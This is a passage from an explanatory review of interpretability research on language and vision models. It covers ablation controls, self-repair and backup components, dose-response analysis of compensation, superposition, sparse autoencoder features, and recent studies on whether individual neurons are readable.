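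In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, the real and shuffled ablations lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Averaged over 12 blocks, the real ablation lowered it by 0.34 percentage points, and the difference between the two was probably less than 0.05 points. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the comparison can detect when removing a block's content matters.

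The shuffled change can do more damage than the real ablation. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can put large values into channels that normally have small ones, so Kousar and Zia also tried leaving each change in its own channel and flipping the sign of about half the changes. In MambaVision, this gave nearly the same results.

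Resampling doesn't solve the problem of size, because it changes a unit's activation more than mean ablation does. If the activation has variance σ², the average squared change is σ² when the mean replaces it and 2σ² when an independent sample does, because both values vary. The typical change is therefore √2, or about 1.4, times as large. In MambaVision, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none.

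For a single neuron, the equivalent test would be to add a shuffled version of the change to the residual stream. If zeroing the neuron changes the stream by a vector of length 5, the control adds a vector with the same coordinates in a different order, so its length is also 5. The test could give a different result for a group of neurons than for each one alone. In Kousar and Zia's tests on the small MambaVision, attention blocks seemed to contribute little individually, but removing all of them together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered it by at most 7.8.

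### New prompts, saturated scores and misplaced edits

Choosing the neurons with the largest measured effects favors those whose effects were overestimated by chance, so a fair test uses prompts that played no part in the selection. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this for attention heads in GPT-2 small, on the task of copying a sequence of four words. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples, then ablated each one on 100 others.

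Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the effect of the selected five, so their effect on copying is real.

The heads may not be specific to copying. Huang also ablated them during simple arithmetic and compared the damage on the two tasks. Ablating the selected heads harmed copying more than arithmetic, but about 8% of random draws showed at least as large a difference, and 27% did in a rerun with 500 examples. A second task is needed to show that an effect is specific, because testing on new prompts only shows that it recurs.

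The same experiments show why accuracy can be a poor measure. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic examples right, so no ablation could lower its score, however much it disrupted the model. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. Log-probability could still fall in both cases. Probability can have the same problem as accuracy. Zhang and Nanda's head went undetected because a probability of 0.03 has little room to fall.

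Finally, the code has to change the intended unit. Huang found that an existing program for ablating attention heads zeroed part of the attention block's output. A matrix has already mixed the heads' outputs together by that point, so the program removed part of the mixture rather than a single head. When Huang compared this with zeroing a head before the mixing, the two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common.

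Anyone ablating MLP neurons can make the same mistake. Each coordinate of an MLP block's output contains contributions from all its neurons, so zeroing coordinate 157 of the output doesn't ablate neuron 157. A correct edit changes the block's output by exactly the neuron's activation times its write vector, which is simple to check by comparing the output before and after the edit.

### A checklist for an ablation result

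1. Report the value that replaced each activation and the tokens at which it did so. Check in the code that nothing else changed directly.
2. If the claim is about what a neuron carries, give it values from other inputs as well as zero.
3. Compare the selected neurons with many random sets that match them by layer and activity. Where the change is large, add a shuffled change of the same size.
4. Select neurons on one set of prompts and test them on another. Include a second task if the claim is that they are specific to the first.
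5. Measure the logit margin or log-probability along with accuracy, and report the margin before the intervention.
6. Before calling a group necessary, test its subsets. If there are too many to test, sample them.

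## Why a model can keep working after a neuron is removed

Ablation measures a neuron's importance by how much damage removing it causes, so it works only if the rest of the network doesn't compensate for the loss. In the simplest case of compensation, two neurons do the same job, and one can still do it when the other is removed.

Units D and E from the attribution example are such a pair. The margin is 2 × min(D + E, 1) and both activations are 1, so the margin stays at 2 if either unit is removed and falls to 0 only if both are.

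This is redundancy. E has the same activation before and after D is removed. In self-repair, the ablation changes another component's contribution. Suppose the margin is 2 × (D + F), where F is a later unit with the activation max(0, 1 − D). While D is 1, F is 0. If D falls to 0, F rises to 1, so the margin stays at 2.

| Intervention | Margin with D and E | Margin with D and F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
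| D at zero | 2 | 2 |
| The other unit at zero | 2 | 2 |
| Both at zero | 0 | 0 |
| D at zero, the other unit frozen | 2 | 0 |

Freezing a unit means holding it at the activation it had in the unedited run. Only freezing distinguishes the two cases, because it prevents F's activation from rising.

Redundancy may explain why chairs were hard to remove from generated conference rooms, and why Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each change the same answer. The evidence for self-repair comes mostly from attention heads and whole layers, but MLP neurons in late layers also contribute to it.

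### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name in the sentences about Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found other heads that don't normally copy the name but start copying it when the name movers are knocked out. They called these heads backup name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups work. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' increased contribution was supporting the answer. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage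 as the sum of their separate effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they ablated one layer's attention by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and recompute everything after it.

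For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and also deprives later layers of their input. In one example, layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was ablated. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would therefore lower that logit by only about 0.3.

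One earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training technique that disables random units and so might lead a model to develop backups. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would favor models that still work when some components fail.

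### Normalisation and erasure

The experiments on names and facts used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text, ablating one attention head at a time in several model families. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

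Even heads with no attention or MLP block after them showed self-repair. The cause was normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

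Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The scaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, because the 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Averaged across many layers, this effect compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect, which Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. It is a side effect of arithmetic, so no component has to act as a backup. Because zero ablation can change the stream's length especially strongly, Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it or freezing the divisor.

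Another part of self-repair came from neurons in late MLP blocks. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron that depends on the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes the 1.0, but the neuron also stops subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP block, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect.

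Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their effects partly cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism.

They offer a tentative reason why real backups might exist. Each layer may reduce whatever error remains in the draft answer held in the residual stream. If an early head has already copied the name, a later head has no error to correct, but if someone ablates the early head, the later head can correct the error that remains. In support of this, they found that the backup heads also move names in some ordinary text. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying the name. However, some common types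 of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements, so the idea can't cover every component.

### Ablation as a dose

Anti-erasure suggests that a component can appear to compensate while doing what it always does. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair generally works this way. They varied the input gradually, because an ordinary ablation compares only before and after and so can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that responds in proportion to its input.

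Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. The researchers measured the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified a core of one or two neurons that support the right verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 52.7% in Llama-3-8B, which has a single core neuron, and by 53.9% to 56.6% in the other three models, which have two each. All four still gave the right answer on average. Ahmad and colleagues say the core carries more than half of the effect. However, swapping the model's entire internal state with the partner's would reverse the verdict and reduce the margin by 200%, so the core accounts for a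 little over a quarter of the difference between the two verdicts, which is still a large share for one or two neurons.

The next step is to set a core neuron to values between and beyond the two natural ones. Let m be the midpoint of its activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. The forced value is

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ,

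where λ is the dose. For example, suppose the neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, m = 4 and Δ = −4. A dose of +1 gives 6, the normal value. A dose of 0 gives 4, which removes the signal that distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 gives 2, which inverts it.

In this example, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than inverts the signal instead of removing it. On the false statement, where Δ is +4, setting it to zero gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the normal signal. Setting the neuron to its average over equal numbers of true and false statements gives a dose near 0 in typical pairs. Resampling its value from true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on which kind the replacement comes from. According to Ahmad and colleagues, much of the apparent noise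 in self-repair comes from experimenters unknowingly giving different doses.

At each dose, they then measured the contribution E_r of a later component r by replacing r's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how far the margin fell. E_r is positive if r supports the right verdict and negative if r opposes it. They took the replacement value from a run on the partner statement with the same dose applied to the core, so at λ = 0 the core has the same activation on both statements.

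They fitted a straight line to each component's contributions:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

The intercept own_r is what r contributes when the core gives no information about the verdict. The slope γ_r is how strongly r responds to the core. We call a component with a positive slope a relay, since it supports the verdict more when the core's signal is stronger, and one with a negative slope a counterweight.

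Neuron 8773 in the last layer of Mistral-7B is a counterweight, with own_r ≈ −0.39 and γ_r ≈ −0.40:

| Dose λ | Core's signal | Contribution on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | normal | −0.79 |
| +½ | halved | −0.59 |
| 0 | removed | −0.39 |
| −½ | half inverted | −0.19 |
| −1 | inverted | +0.01 |

The measured contributions, averaged over true and false statements, were −0.76 at +1 and +0.04 at −1. The neuron's write vector promotes the word "false", but replacing its activation with the partner's value improves the model's verdict on both kinds of statement. Its activation must therefore be higher on true statements, where it pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

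Removing the core's signal halves this opposition. Someone who saw only the results at +1 and 0 might conclude that the neuron had begun making up for the lost signal, when its existing opposition had only shrunk in proportion to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues interpret compensation in general this way. A model might learn such neurons because training penalises confident mistakes, which is the reason Wang and colleagues tentatively give for the heads in GPT-2 that lower the correct name's score.

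### How well the dose account holds up

Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 passed the test for following the law, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were channels of attention heads or mixtures of units. The test checks only whether the slope is reliably different from zero, so passing it shows that a component responds to the core, but not that the response follows a straight line.

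Doses left out of the fit give better evidence on the shape. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at +1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at +½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the component's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model. These results count against a switch that stays off until the signal has nearly gone. But both new doses lie between doses used in the fit, and a curve with a quadratic term predicted the new results more accurately. The evidence supports a smooth, roughly proportional response more than an exact linear law.

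The weights are separate evidence that the connection exists before any ablation. Components whose read vectors were more closely aligned with the core's write vector tended to have steeper slopes, in either direction (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). The alignment doesn't predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates with the component's effect in the unedited model about as well as with the slope.

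Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The two results are compatible because swapping a neuron's activation for another natural value doesn't shorten the residual stream the way deletion usually does.

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the name movers in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest, with a slope of −0.89, was a head that lowers the correct name's score. Five of the others were known backups, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The backups were already partly active before any ablation, with a direct contribution of 0.57, which is consistent with this result.

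The word "counterweight" can mislead because it refers only to a negative slope, and a neuron with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the verdict in the normal run. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an intercept of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so on its fitted line it contributes almost nothing at +1 and 0.19 in favour of the right verdict at −1. It looks more like a backup that is idle in the normal run and takes over gradually. Even a perfect straight line therefore wouldn't show that all compensation comes from neurons ceasing to oppose the verdict.

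The account has other limits. Apart from the ten heads in GPT-2, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and read the verdict at a single token. They selected components whose write vectors promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. The law applies only to doses between −1 and +1, and responses flatten out beyond that range. Ordinary ablations often give doses outside it. In GPT-2 small, setting one of the two name movers they tested to its average did so for 40% of prompt pairs. Ahmad and colleagues also say their results don't rule out components that stay inactive until an ablation switches them on.

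### Finding backups by removing components together

An inactive backup is hard to find in the unedited model. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation and gradient, and that ablating either one can have no effect. When they do match in this way, no score based only on those measurements can distinguish them, so the gradient methods used to screen neurons can miss backups.

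Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of components already known to matter. For every other component u it calculates

score = (effect of ablating u after removing S) − (effect of ablating u in the intact model).

In the example with D and F, let S contain only D. Ablating F has no effect in the intact model but lowers the margin by 2 once D is gone, so F scores 2. An irrelevant unit scores 0. Unit E, D's redundant partner, would also score 2, so the score finds both kinds of substitute, and telling them apart still requires freezing. In practice, Gong and colleagues measure the change in the model's whole output distribution, so the method doesn't require the right answer.

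Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the 141 other heads. When one of the eight known backups was compared with another head chosen at random, the method ranked the backup higher 94.1% of the time. The best score computed from the intact model alone, a corrected gradient estimate from Kramár and colleagues, reached 66.5%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. The backups' importance therefore depends on which heads are missing rather than on how much the model has been disrupted.

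The top eight heads in the ranking served the same kind of function as the eight known backups, although the two sets did not match exactly. Freezing the top-ranked heads after removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the new heads made the explanation of the behaviour more complete. They kept only the heads in the proposed explanation, set all others to their averages, and measured how much removing the name movers lowered the margin. Without the backup heads, the effect differed from that in the full model by 0.47. Adding the top eight reduced the difference to 0.24.

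The evidence is weaker beyond this well-studied example. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of attention head, the scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to choose S first, and Gong and colleagues tested it on heads, not neurons. Scoring all 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with two ablations per neuron, would take more than 900,000 runs for each choice of S and batch of prompts. A gradient-based version found the backup heads almost as well, at 93.8%, and may be more practical for neurons.

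### What a null result means

If ablating a neuron doesn't change the measured output, the model can produce that output on those prompts without the neuron's normal activation. Deleting that neuron alone therefore won't remove a behaviour measured by that output on those prompts, whatever the reason. But the neuron may still have contributed to the output in the unedited run.

Comparing a neuron's direct effect with the effect of ablating it can reveal a contribution that ablation alone would miss. If the neuron's activation and write vector add 0.8 to the logit margin, but ablating it lowers the margin by only 0.1, something has offset the other 0.7. Freezing the normalisation divisor shows how much of the offset comes from rescaling. Freezing later neurons and heads, one group at a time, shows which groups' contributions changed.

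A neuron with a small direct effect may still matter. If it is in an early layer, it may act entirely through later layers, and freezing those layers would remove its effect. The neuron could also be a backup for a component that is still in place, in which case ablating it will have no effect until the experimenter removes that component.

Partial self-repair is less of a problem for finding the most important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so even one that loses 70% of its measured effect may still stand out. Self-repair matters more for components near the cut-off, where differences in how much it hides can change which ones an investigator keeps.

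## Is the single neuron the right unit?

Most of the experiments so far intervene on single neurons or sets of them. If a network spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts, ablating one neuron removes only part of a concept and also damages others. This worry led most researchers to study other units, and Shone and Dunlap report that few current tools for interpreting language models work with neurons. In late 2026, they and others argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

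### Three concepts in two neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

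In a made-up example, a layer has two gated neurons, A and B, whose activations can be negative. It represents French with the activations (1, 0), chess with (−1, 1) and cooking with (−1, −1). A later layer scores each concept by multiplying the two activations by the corresponding numbers in the concept's pattern and adding the results, with negative totals set to zero. On a text about chess, the score for chess is (−1 × −1) + (1 × 1) = 2. The total for French is −1, so its score is 0, and cooking also scores 0.

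| Text | A | B | Scores, no ablation | Scores, A at zero | Scores, B at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | French 1 | none | French 1 |
| Chess | −1 | 1 | chess 2 | chess 1 | chess 1, cooking 1 |
| Cooking | −1 | −1 | cooking 2 | cooking 1 | chess 1, cooking 1 |

Setting neuron A to zero removes French and halves the chess and cooking scores. Setting neuron B to zero doesn't affect French, but the later layer can no longer distinguish chess from cooking. Someone who ablated A and measured only French would call A a French neuron. Ablating either neuron alone can't remove chess without affecting another concept.

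The layer also makes mistakes when concepts occur together. In a French text about chess, the two patterns add up to (0, 1). The score for chess is 1 and the score for French is 0, so the French goes undetected. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. In the theoretical models that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) surveys, a single linear map can recover every combination of concepts only if the number of neurons grows nearly as fast as the square of the number of concepts present at once. With twice as many concepts present, the layer would need almost four times as many neurons.

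A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the model predicts that token perfectly, but otherwise it can only narrow the next token to three equally likely options. Its average loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model can always narrow the next token to two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

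Bricken and colleagues also trained real models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminates superposition, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't prove that a model uses superposition, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls superposition a hypothesis for large language models.

### Explanations that change with the text

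Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much this interpretation depends on the choice of texts. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia passages, and novels. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start of each sentence.

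On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they were historical statements that began with a date, and in the novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Looking at only one of these collections would have suggested a clear but misleading explanation of what the neuron does.

Annotators looked at the top ten sentences for randomly chosen neurons, and both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets. They found one in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

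Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's vector space. The four collections occupy different regions, so a neuron's top sentences come from a different region for each collection. Nearby sentences also tend to be alike, so the top ten often share a topic even if the neuron is unrelated to it. The annotators also varied widely in how readily they saw patterns.

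Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, but chance would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs in one collection, and in far fewer in all four.

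This study is limited evidence against MLP neurons because it examined coordinates of the residual stream, which are a more arbitrary choice of unit. Random directions in the same space were just as misleading as single coordinates, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets. Replacing neurons with other directions therefore doesn't solve the problem, but testing an explanation on several kinds of text can reveal it.

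### Shared neurons and dedicated neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied MLP neurons in seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons. If a probe using one neuron can recognise a property of the text, that neuron is a candidate for representing that property.

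For two-word phrases such as "prime factors", they found many single neurons that seemed to detect the phrase almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 highest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at its top examples would have missed both phrases.

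Combining such neurons can remove the ambiguity. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word when it was paired with a different one. Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Phrases suit superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any token, so two of them can't occur at once and interfere with each other, as French and chess do in the example.

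The probe shows that the sum contains the information, but not that later layers use it. If a probe needs several neurons, that doesn't prove superposition. A model could recognise living female footballers with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. A probe for living female footballers would then need all three neurons, even though each has a single clear meaning.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seemed dedicated to one kind of text. One responded to French, and another to the word "return" only in Go programs. Setting such neurons to zero at every token harmed predictions in the relevant kind of text and barely affected predictions in other text. But the damage was much smaller in larger models. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter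 model, which has about 524,000.

They caution that proving a neuron has only one meaning is extremely difficult, because a rare second use may not appear in any sample. In one probe's test data, a neuron identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly. Closer inspection showed that paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section titles.

### Learned features as units

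Bricken and colleagues replaced neurons with the learned features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their language model had a single layer with 512 neurons. They trained the SAE on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and it learned to approximate each one as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of 512 activations and b is a constant. Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ, which is a particular combination of neurons, and fᵢ is how active the feature is on the current token. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ, which keeps all but a few features inactive at a time. The main dictionary had 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons.

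An experimenter ablates feature i by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations and running the rest of the model, and inserts it by setting fᵢ to a high value. These are the same interventions as in GAN Dissection, applied to a fixed combination of neurons instead of a single neuron. In the made-up layer, a good dictionary would contain the three patterns for French, chess and cooking. Ablating the chess feature would change the activations on a chess text from (−1, 1) to (0, 0) without changing the activations on the other two texts, which ablating A or B can't do.

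One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When Bricken and colleagues forced the feature to its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script.

No single neuron corresponds to the Arabic feature. Its direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Ablating neurons one at a time would probably never have revealed a unit for Arabic.

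Bricken and colleagues chose this example because it was easy to analyse, so they also scored a wider sample. One of them rated 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations, not only the highest. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and Cammarata gives the maximum as 14. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also reports that features ranked above neurons in a vision model, from a pilot with 100 random neurons and 100 random SAE features.

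The disadvantage is that the features only approximate the activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the loss rose 21% as much as it did when they set the whole MLP block to zero. This comparison makes the error look small, because deleting the block does so much damage. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neurons don't have this problem, because their contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the MLP block's output.

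Principal components are a simpler way to combine neurons. They are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared them with neurons in AlexNet. The most important components accounted for more of the network's function than the most important neurons, and participants in a user study found the components easier to interpret.

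*Network Dissection* had found that AlexNet's units matched far more concepts than random mixtures of those units did. The two results are compatible, since principal components are well-chosen mixtures rather than random ones. But a layer can't have more principal components than neurons, so if it represents more concepts than it has neurons, there won't be enough components for each concept to have its own.

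### Are neurons readable?

The 2026 studies that favour neurons support different claims. One is that people can understand what a neuron does. Another is that only a few neurons matter at each token. Neither implies that one neuron controls one concept, as an experimenter hopes when switching off a single neuron.

Most of the new evidence is about readability. Cammarata's essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", because a gated neuron can add or subtract its write vector. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron with one clear job at each pole can still have two different jobs, and ablating it on every text would remove both.

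Cammarata also suggests that a neuron may look polysemantic because its original role gradually extended to related ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The first and last of these look unrelated unless you know that the neuron responded to "diy" in between.

The essay also reinterprets an early example of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100%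 of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that a shortage of neurons wasn't what made the original ones hard to interpret.

The estimate for Qwen3-32B depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. The neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that the inputs that activate a neuron weakly are often very different from those that activate it strongly, and proposed describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations, while Cammarata gives more weight to strong ones. This difference, along with the change from a one-layer model to a much larger one, may explain part of the gap between Bricken's median score of 0 and Cammarata's estimate of 90%.

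Learned features are also less specific when they are weakly active. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active.

Tigges and colleagues tested written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is easy, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues had shown that wrong descriptions could also score well when the alternatives were random passages.

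In a harder test of whether a description captures a neuron's effect, Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are much better than those for the GPT-4 descriptions of 2023, although they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

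In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. Because each neuron's write vector is fixed, they describe a neuron as a vector that steers the model in certain contexts. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron contributes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

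They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In the made-up layer, neuron A does this on every chess text, adding 1 to the chess score and 1 to the cooking score. The finding suggests that such arrangements are uncommon in the models they tested, but it doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept in some texts and a different one in others.

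To interpret the write vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens uses derivatives averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add noise that corrupts the average, so some of the readings may be wrong.

The choice of texts could also affect all these results, as it did for BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this objection to the work of Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so explaining how they process ordinary text is not enough. The post suggests testing models on gibberish, patterns they must learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safety training.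 It reports no such tests, so it gives a reason to check the descriptions on other texts but no evidence that they fail.

### How many neurons matter at each token?

Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model can do without, because readable neurons would be of limited use if every prediction depended on all of them. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. The 320 neurons are different for each token, so this doesn't mean that the model could permanently lose 92.2% of its neurons.

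*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether this holds across 23 other open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. The table shows the results for the four dense families.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
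|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

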